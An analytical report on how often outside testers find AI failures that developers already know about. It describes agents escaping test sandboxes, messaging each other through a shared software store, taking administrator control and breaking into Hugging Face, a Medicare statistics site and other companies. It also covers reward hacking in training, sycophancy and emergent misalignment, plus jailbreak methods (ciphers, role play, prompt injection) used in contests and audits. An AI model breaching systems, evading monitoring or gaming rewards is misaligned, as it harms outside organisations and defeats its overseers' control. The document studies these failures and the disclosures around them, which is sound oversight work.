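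The second contest was a week-long public demonstration of an improved version of the classifiers in February 2025. Entrants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The contest drew 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had used a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because its finder had to feed in parts of an answer, and the other two didn't meet the rules for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

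The successful entrants mostly used ciphers, role play, innocent substitutes for dangerous words and prompt injection, all familiar kinds of attack. Before the contest, Anthropic had tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on the improved system and 4.4 per cent had worked, so it already knew of about 440 prompts that got past the classifiers. It seems to have lacked a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic doesn't say outright that the winning jailbreak was new, but it had offered $20,000 for such a method and had presumably fixed any that it knew about.

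The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and update the defences. Even so, an average entrant spent about 11 hours and had roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of finding the universal jailbreak.

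### FAR.AI's audit

Researchers can also look for missed failures by testing how easy they are to find. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four developers. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke common jailbreaks into 67 components, such as personas, encodings and follow-up questions. They took most of these from papers, code repositories and online forums. Software combined the components at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

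The researchers used the attacks to seek help in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal for an area if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set. The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one area.

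| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The counts are more likely to be too low than too high. Compared with human judgements, the automated graders missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of other responses. A universal jailbreak in this audit produces detailed and relevant answers, but the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, so following them might not work.

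Every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google and SpaceXAI therefore had little reason to be surprised by the types of attack, though many of the specific attacks were probably new to them. Timm and colleagues had adapted most of the published tricks because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts.

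Neither company seems to have needed outsiders to find these failures. Random search requires no special insight, and at these prices a developer could run it many times before a launch. The audit can't show whether staff at the two companies hadn't run a search like this or had run one and released the models anyway.

Ten of the expert attacks were universal for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. This suggests that SpaceXAI knew about the biology problem and dealt with it, although an unrelated change in training could have had the same effect.

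Outsiders could still find failures in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean results, but not with Timm and colleagues' toolkit. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. These attacks cost more but can work better on well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks, and an alleged cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had already surfaced soon after its launch.

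OpenAI and Anthropic had also worked with outside testers before. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, says the organisation found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both developers on them. Timm and colleagues think the strength of the 2026 models comes from more than a year of work on layered defences. Outsiders may have found less in 2026 partly because the developers had fixed flaws that outsiders reported in 2025. FAR.AI gave all four developers the details of the newer jailbreaks in an unredacted report before publishing.

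### Two developers test each other

A rival developer is an unusual outsider because it has its own red team and tests but can't see the other company's records. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons this seemed worthwhile. Companies do much of this research in private and publish it late or never, which can leave blind spots, and there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single team to try them all.

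Anthropic had a Claude-based agent play users and invent situations to test the models over thousands of simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often complied with plainly harmful requests when their standing instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and buying drugs, and in most cases a simple direct request was enough. Both companies had relaxed some of the filters outside their models for the exercise, so the finished products might have blocked these answers. Every model except OpenAI's o3 also showed some sycophancy, which here included agreeing with users who seemed delusional.

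OpenAI (2025) published its response on the same day, a rare public example of a developer comparing outside findings with its own. OpenAI had already found internally that its reasoning models, such as o3, did well on tests of this sort. The weaknesses Anthropic reported generally matched problems OpenAI was already researching. OpenAI described only a few scenarios as more specialised than its usual ones, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behaviour", and conversations that drift into gratitude and spirituality.

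This evidence suggests that OpenAI already knew about most of the kinds of failure Anthropic found. It certainly knew about sycophancy, because it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o over it in April. But a company can be working on harmful requests in general without having seen GPT-4.1 help plan an attack on a sporting event. "This matches our priorities" means that staff expected a failure, but it doesn't establish that anyone had recorded it.

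OpenAI also tested Claude and found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests for made-up facts and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic learned about limitations in its models from the results, but they don't say which ones it hadn't known about.

One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its red-teamers had written to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did well, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the attacks were aimed at other models. An outsider who uses a ready-made test may therefore miss failures specific to the model being tested. A rival has to build up the familiarity with the product that internal testers already have.

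### Emergent misalignment

Most of the testers described so far were looking for something specific, usually a way past a safeguard, but academic researchers sometimes come across a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The best-known recent example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025. Their team included Owain Evans, who had been a mentor on the GPT-3 deception test.

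The researchers fine-tuned language models, meaning that they trained them further, on a small set of examples of computer code with security holes. The models became broadly misaligned, even on subjects unrelated to programming.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that the researchers also ran. They trained on the same vulnerable code, but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The insecure code can't have been the whole cause, since it was the same in both cases. The difference seems to come from the intention that the examples imply, whether to harm the person asking or to teach a class.

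A developer could miss this because the model behaves normally at release and the failure appears only after someone trains it further. Even then, a team that had fine-tuned the model on code would test the code it writes and have no particular reason to ask it about anything else.

Four months after the first paper, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which credits Betley and colleagues with the discovery. The OpenAI researchers therefore probably hadn't already studied the effect in any depth, though someone else at the company could have seen a fine-tuned model behave oddly and not investigated it.

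It is harder to establish how much the result surprised experts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, so the journal's editors and referees evidently thought the result important, but they may not have found it unexpected. Later researchers have at least treated the breadth of the effect as a puzzle. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that if narrow training had only a narrow effect, there would be nothing to explain.

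The OpenAI researchers quickly extended the original finding. They got the same effect from bad examples in other fields, from reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. They then compared the internal activity of models before and after fine-tuning, and found patterns that corresponded to misaligned characters. One, which they called a "toxic persona", had an especially strong influence. They could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening such patterns. Monitoring the toxic persona sometimes also revealed that a training run was going wrong before tests of the model's answers did.

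They also found that a little more fine-tuning on harmless examples, even ones unrelated to safety, reversed the misalignment. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), outside researchers Dubiński and colleagues later showed that this kind of training can hide the problem from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resemble the original training material. A developer that checked its remedy only with general questions could therefore record the failure as fixed when it wasn't.

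In this case outsiders supplied the idea, and OpenAI's staff could then test it widely. The staff could have run the first experiment themselves, since it needed only examples of bad code and some questions about other topics, but they either didn't think of it or didn't pursue it.

### Why outsiders found these failures, and how often they do

Several of the findings came from groups that combined skills companies often keep in separate teams. CAISI's testers knew both conventional hacking and AI agents. UK AISI put jailbreak and biosecurity specialists together. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) estimates that about a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and says the companies probably don't have a tester fluent in each. Outsiders can include doctors and lawyers who notice errors that an engineer wouldn't.

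It also helped to test the whole product. The configuration flaws UK AISI found lay in how the parts fitted together, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them, and CAISI's chain needed both the agent and the software around it. Finding emergent misalignment took a new idea about where to look. FAR.AI's audit is the exception. A random mixture of public tricks was enough to break two leading models, so outsiders sometimes find failures only because a developer hasn't done fairly routine work.

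These successes don't show that outsiders usually find something new. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which government findings to describe, in posts meant to show that the collaboration was worthwhile. Such posts are unlikely to mention testers who found only failures the developer already knew about.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 findings, 100 new to the developer and 900 repeats. If half of the new findings but only 2 per cent of the repeats become public, the public sees 50 new findings and 18 repeats. Nearly three quarters of the published findings are new, compared with a tenth of all findings.

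Longpre points out that people who find a flaw often tell one company or nobody, so some new findings never become public either. The total number of new failures is therefore higher than the record suggests. This doesn't help much in estimating what share of outside findings are new, because people who stay silent usually can't tell whether theirs is new or a repeat.

The clearest cases also involved unusual access. Longpre counts UK AISI as a second-party tester, closer to a contractor than to a member of the public. Its staff worked with unreleased safeguards and did not risk being banned. A researcher with an ordinary subscription is in much the same position as the 339 people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers, except that those people had a grader that showed when they had succeeded.

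## When did developers learn of failures that later became public?

For a few failures, developers and governments have published enough dates to work out roughly who knew what and when. The useful dates are when the failure happened, when someone at the company first noticed it, when the people who could stop a launch or test learned of it, and when the public did. These dates can be months apart.

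### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

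OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. OpenAI updates ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

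OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the launch, but the company had no release test for it, so nobody measured it in the new version. Its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of release testing. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. They didn't name sycophancy as a problem, though some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

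OpenAI then had to weigh those impressions against its automated tests, which looked good, and data from a small group of users, who seemed to like the new version. It launched the version and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was weak evidence against this failure. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model would probably do well when users rate it. The update had also been trained partly on user ratings, so a trial that relied on users' approval was likely to favour whatever the training had exaggerated. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which models of human preferences often scored convincing sycophantic answers above more accurate ones, so OpenAI's staff could have known about the problem from published work.

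After the launch, OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An outsider's report of the flattery might have been useful on Friday evening, but by Sunday night OpenAI already knew about the problem.

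Georgetown Law's claim that OpenAI went ahead "despite recognized issues" goes a little further than the evidence. The people who approved the launch knew that some testers were uneasy, but there is no public sign that anyone had told them the model was sycophantic. The brief itself leaves open what OpenAI knew before 25 April and what the company's internal research and messages would show. Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in making it look like an honest mistake. But the company also admitted to the testers' unease and the missing test, both of which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

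The brief also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. With more time, the uneasy testers might have worked out what was bothering them, but the automated results would not have changed, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good.

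### Dates for the 2026 incidents

The failures that made news in 2026 mostly involved AI agents that got into other organisations' computers during training or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, separately, into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real systems during tests run by Irregular, an Israeli company that assesses models for all four. UK AISI had a similar problem with one of its own tests. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed its models' breaches on 30 July, the earliest of which happened in April.

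| Failure | When it happened | When the developer's staff first noticed | When decision-makers knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 24–25 April 2025 | Unease before launch; clear by 27 April | Unease before launch; clear by about 27 April | Users from 24 April; full account on 2 May |
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | Warning signs from about 26 May; link to the attack found on 20 July | Unknown, but by 21 July | Attack on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
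| Medicare website (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | Unknown | 24 September, Australian time |
| Irregular's tests (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Unknown, but by late July | Unknown, but by 30 July | 30 July |
| Irregular's tests (OpenAI) | Unknown | Irregular reported it on 29 July | Unknown, but by 4 August | 4 August |
| UK AISI's test (OpenAI) | 25–28 July 2026 | UK AISI reported it on 3 August | Unknown, but by 4 August | 4 August |
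| Irregular's tests (Google) | May 2026 | Irregular reported it in late July | Unknown | About 18 September |

For most of the failures, the date when decision-makers learned of them is unknown, or only a latest possible date is known. Companies tend to write that "OpenAI" or "Google" learned of something, which could mean an engineer on night duty or the chief executive. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*, Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and Altman didn't mention the Medicare breach. He may have chosen not to raise it, or he may not have known about it. The difference matters a lot for judging the company, but no published date shows whether Altman knew.

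### Known but not acted on

The warning in the sycophancy case was vague. OpenAI's staff had more specific warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with others through a shared software store, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

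The agents kept working until the store failed under the load late on 4 July. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses fixed, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had got back onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

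OpenAI's staff fixed one instance of the failure quickly and competently. But agents still looked for a way out of the test environment when a task was hard, and a more capable group of agents found another route within about a day of the tests restarting. If the staff had treated this behaviour as the problem, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off after 6 July.

How much blame the staff deserve depends on how clear the signs were at the time. The agents' task in the 27 June test was to break into software, so an on-call engineer could reasonably have taken some hostile-looking network activity for the test working as intended. The May sighting of unauthorised internet access is harder to excuse, because the environment was supposed to prevent such access. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

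The public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings in May and June, and no outside group has published a check of it. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's top executives may also have received an earlier warning. The *New York Times* reported in September that two employees had emailed them months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to DT Next's version of the story, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, and the employees say that no extra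 security followed. The *Times* saw the messages but hasn't published them in full, and the employees are anonymous. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

If the report is accurate, the executives knew of a weakness in monitoring before they could have known about the attack on Hugging Face. Knowing that is different from having seen agents reach the internet, and arguably harder to defend, because poor monitoring makes staff likely to miss many failures, and executives who have accepted that can't say much in their own favour when one is found.

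### Recorded but unread

The Medicare breach began during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had an agent look up public spending on medicines. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a Medicare statistics site run by another, Services Australia. It got past the site's controls and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

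The most detailed timeline is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. It dates the breach to between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

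OpenAI had therefore held the evidence for up to 54 days before anyone there is known to have understood it. Staff could not read billions of runs. They could only search them automatically, and someone first had to decide to look for agents breaking into outside websites. OpenAI began the review after the Hugging Face incident, without which the Medicare run might still be unread. The same may be true of an intrusion in May at RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* says that OpenAI revealed its agents' part in the intrusion only after the Hugging Face incident, but does not say when OpenAI found out.

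Training can reinforce a failure that nobody has noticed. Sabin reports that when OpenAI looked back through its training, it found that agents had sometimes received positive rewards after exploiting their environment. In one example, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for completing the task. These rewards made the behaviour more likely, while staff apparently hadn't noticed it.

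Sometimes the people who read the record aren't the ones who decide what to do about it. The responders of 27 June knew about the agents' message board. But OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, when staff were repairing the software store, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know that the board existed or that the agents' messages mattered. Others at the company had had this information for at least eight days, or nearly six weeks counting from the sighting in May. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how serious each one is, and who has the authority to stop the activity.

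Services Australia was slow to notice too. Its own systems hadn't detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). When OpenAI's email finally came, it went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and it stayed there for about 35 hours.

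### Learned from the victim or a tester

A developer can also learn of a failure after others do because it happens on someone else's computers. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July. It had worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible and had gone to the police, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, whose models turned out to be behind the attack, contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any of its data.

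On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems, where agents had by then gained extensive access. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. While investigating, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies compared their findings and established that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

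OpenAI found part of the answer without help, but the alert that started its investigation came from an attack on its own systems, which wasn't part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. If the agents hadn't attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might have continued to see itself as a possible victim until Hugging Face followed up the server name.

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) published an account of tests by UK AISI and Irregular. UK AISI had started a hacking test on 25 July, with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another developer's models. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after noticing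 the transfers, and the public learned of it the next day. OpenAI doesn't mention having noticed either event itself.

Irregular's tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. In one of OpenAI's cases, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Google's models had done something very similar in May, and TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports Google's statement that Irregular informed it in late July. The earliest date on which Google is known to have heard of the intrusions is therefore about two to three months after they happened.

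None of the developers has said why Irregular's warning took so long, and Irregular hasn't said when it first noticed the problem. Irregular sent the warnings about a week after OpenAI's announcement on Hugging Face, which may have prompted it to go back through its own records. If so, one public disclosure led to the discovery of older failures at several companies. The public dates also fit the possibility that Irregular found the problem independently.

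These cases count against the idea that a developer has probably already seen a failure, at least when its model acts on other people's systems. Google had hired a specialist company to test Gemini, but as far as anyone has shown, Google didn't know for weeks that the model had entered three real companies' systems. An outsider who found signs of the intrusion in June could have given both Google and Irregular important information.

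### Known but undisclosed

The four developers involved in Irregular's tests provide an unusually good comparison because they all had the basic facts by the end of July. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches were all part of the same issue and said it had informed the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its breaches on 30 July, OpenAI on 4 August, and Meta by late August. Google confirmed its breaches around 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the public heard in stages and Google went last. These later differences therefore came mostly from what each company chose to publish.

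Google told the *Journal* that the intrusions didn't warrant public disclosure because they hadn't harmed the three companies. It also didn't regard them as misalignment, since Gemini had stopped each time it identified a system as a real company's. Google had made sure the three companies knew and had notified the authorities. Irregular added that the breaches were the same issue others had already reported.

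Google's position is reasonable as far as the victims are concerned, since they most needed to know, but it is weaker for everyone else. Gemini had guessed a password to get into one company and used credentials it found online to get into others, and it stopped only once it was inside. Researchers who study how agents behave would want to know both that it broke in and that it stopped. Irregular's point is similarly limited, because although the public knew by August about this kind of failure in Irregular's tests, nobody outside could have known that Gemini was also involved. During those seven weeks, a researcher who found no public reports of such behaviour in Gemini might have wrongly concluded that Google was unaware of it.

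In the Medicare case OpenAI was slow to tell even the victim. Its security team had written up the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives the company's explanation, which was that it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny. (Many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, count 84 days from the breach to the email. They seem to combine an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email, and by Australian time the gap was just under 83 days.)

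OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a short warning and checked the facts afterwards, though checking was sensible because a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. In July, it had reported a flaw to the maker of its software store within about a day, and it told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on the day it found the evidence. Services Australia took the website offline on 15 September, five days after the email arrived. If the agency had responded as quickly to a warning on 12 August, the website would have been offline about four weeks earlier. The agency rated the impact as low, so the delay probably did little practical harm, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that in advance.

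The public waited another two weeks after the email to learn of the breach. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six incident reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework sets a slower process for cases that affect third parties, so the omission followed OpenAI's own rules. By then the Australian government was not in a hurry to publish either. On 18 September a member of a minister's staff asked whether OpenAI was about to make the breach public. The head of information security at Services Australia said in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything unless both sides consented. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

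Some of that delay resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure. The Medicare site was already offline, but OpenAI's agents had reached four Australian government systems, and the others may still have needed fixes. The four weeks before the email are much harder to defend that way, because OpenAI knew about the weakness while the people who could fix it were still unaware of it.

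## How likely is an outside finding to be a repeat?

No developer appears to have published what share of outside findings about its AI models its staff already knew about. Only a developer has the records to calculate that share, but outsiders can work out what it depends on. They can start from some rates of rediscovery measured in research on conventional software.

### Estimating the share from two lists

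Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of a later catch carries marks, they probably marked about a fifth of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be applied to failures. Suppose a developer's staff find *a* failures, outsiders find *b*, and *m* appear on both lists. The share of outside findings that staff already know is *m/b*. If the outsiders' findings resemble a random sample of all the failures, staff should have found roughly the same share of the total, so the total is about *ab/m*. With 60 inside findings, 20 outside findings and 12 in common, the share is 60 per cent and the total is about 100.

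The assumption of a random sample is the weak point, because some failures are much easier to find than others. In an invented example, a model has 100 failures, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Staff find 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Outsiders, who have less time and access, find 36 per cent and 4 per cent. The two groups search independently within each half, so staff already know 90 per cent of the easy failures that outsiders find and 30 per cent of the hard ones.

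| | Failures | Found by staff | Found by outsiders | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Hard | 50 | 15 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 20 | 16.8 |

Staff know 60 of the 100 failures, but they already know about 84 per cent of the ones outsiders report, because outsiders mostly find easy failures and staff have found nearly all of those. The formula therefore gives a total of about 71 failures instead of 100. The two groups have found 63 between them, so the developer would expect about eight more. There are actually 37 left, and 34 of those are hard.

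A developer that keeps receiving reports of failures it already knows about may therefore conclude that it has found nearly all of them, when it has only covered the areas where outsiders tend to look. The estimate is also sensitive to chance when the lists are short. If chance produced 15 repeats instead of 17, the estimated total would rise from 71 to 80.

The 84 per cent chance that staff already know about a failure applies only if the outside researcher has no idea how hard it was to find. If it took one obvious request, the chance is 90 per cent. If it took weeks of work and a rare skill, the chance may be nearer 30 per cent, and she would be wrong to drop the finding just because most outside findings are repeats.

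The error can also go the other way. Suppose the outsiders are specialists who find 36 per cent of the hard failures and only 4 per cent of the easy ones. They still make 20 findings, but staff already know only about seven, or 36 per cent, and the formula gives a total of 167. Most outsiders probably resemble the first group, since they use the public product and try tricks they have read about. UK AISI may have been closer to the specialists, especially in its work with Anthropic, where it knew which flaws the company had already documented.

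### Rediscovery in conventional software

Computer security researchers have argued about rediscovery for more than twenty years, partly because it affects whether looking for flaws does any good. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out that someone who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Announcing the flaw has a cost of its own, because attackers learn of it and many users are slow to install the fix. On his model, disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

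*p* × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

where *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, the private cost is the damage from attacks while only a few attackers know of it, and the public cost is the damage after everyone does. If those costs were $2 million and $10 million, *p* would have to exceed 83 per cent.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next. The chance of rediscovery is then at most the share of the program's flaws that people find during its life. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50, the chance is at most 5 per cent. Rescorla found no clear sign in his data that programs were running out of flaws, which suggested that the total was very large and rediscovery rare.

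The invented case above breaks the assumption that all flaws are equally hard to find. Rescorla saw that this assumption mattered, noting that if people always found flaws in the same order, another researcher would soon find any flaw the first one didn't disclose. He thought the assumption was roughly right because researchers look at different parts of a program.

A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment looked for actual cases. Microsoft named a finder for 182 flaws in its security bulletins for 2002 to 2004. Ozment confirmed, from published reports or by writing to the finders, that 14 of these flaws had each been found independently by two or three people. He considered this an undercount because Microsoft may not have credited everyone and people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is out.

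Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, studied a private group's collection of software flaws and the attack code written for them. They wanted to know how often someone else would find and publish a flaw the group was keeping secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw in Chrome, Android, Firefox or OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They included almost only serious flaws, which had the best records.

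| Data | What counted as rediscovery | Share of flaws rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 182 Microsoft flaws with a named finder, 2002–2004 | Two or three people found it independently | 7.7% |
| More than 200 flaws in a private collection, 2002–2016 | Someone else found it and made it public | Median of 0.87% in 90 days and 5.76% in a year; 40% over 14 years |
| 2,679 flaws in four open-source products, 2009–2017 | Two parties reported it, normally before a fix was public | OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9% |

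The two 2017 studies found different rediscovery rates even over the same length of time. Within three months, other people had rediscovered 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws, but under 1 per cent of the private collection. Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in data and method. The private group had picked flaws that were useful for attacks, while vendors receive reports of all kinds of flaws. About 60 per cent of the private collection affected closed-source products, mainly Microsoft's. The collection was also small, with reliable dates for only about 127 flaws, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls it potentially idiosyncratic. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws from people who publish, and use different techniques. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws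 from those a person finds by reading code.

Both results could be right. Skilled attackers may collect more obscure flaws than ordinary bug hunters report, so fewer of theirs would be rediscovered. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that difficulty is the reason, but an outside researcher can still ask whether her own findings are more like the attackers' or the bug hunters'.

None of these rates measures the share of outside reports that insiders already knew about. Ozment's rate compares only named finders, and he presumed that many of the flaws with no named finder were Microsoft's own discoveries. Herr and colleagues counted a match between a company's staff and an outsider when the records showed one. In one Chrome case, Google found a flaw on 17 January 2015 and the Zero Day Initiative, a bounty programme, reported it on 5 February. But people at several companies and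 open-source projects told Herr and colleagues that internal fixes might go unrecorded, and the researchers think many organisations are unlikely to mark an outside report as a repeat of an internal finding. In another Chrome case, the only sign that Google had also found the flaw was a comment by a member of its security team. Herr and colleagues would have missed this rediscovery if a second outsider hadn't reported the same flaw.

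Public records can miss repeats between outsiders too. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Estimates of repeats can also be too high. Herr and colleagues lowered their first estimates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They had counted some Chrome duplicates that came from Google's automated testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

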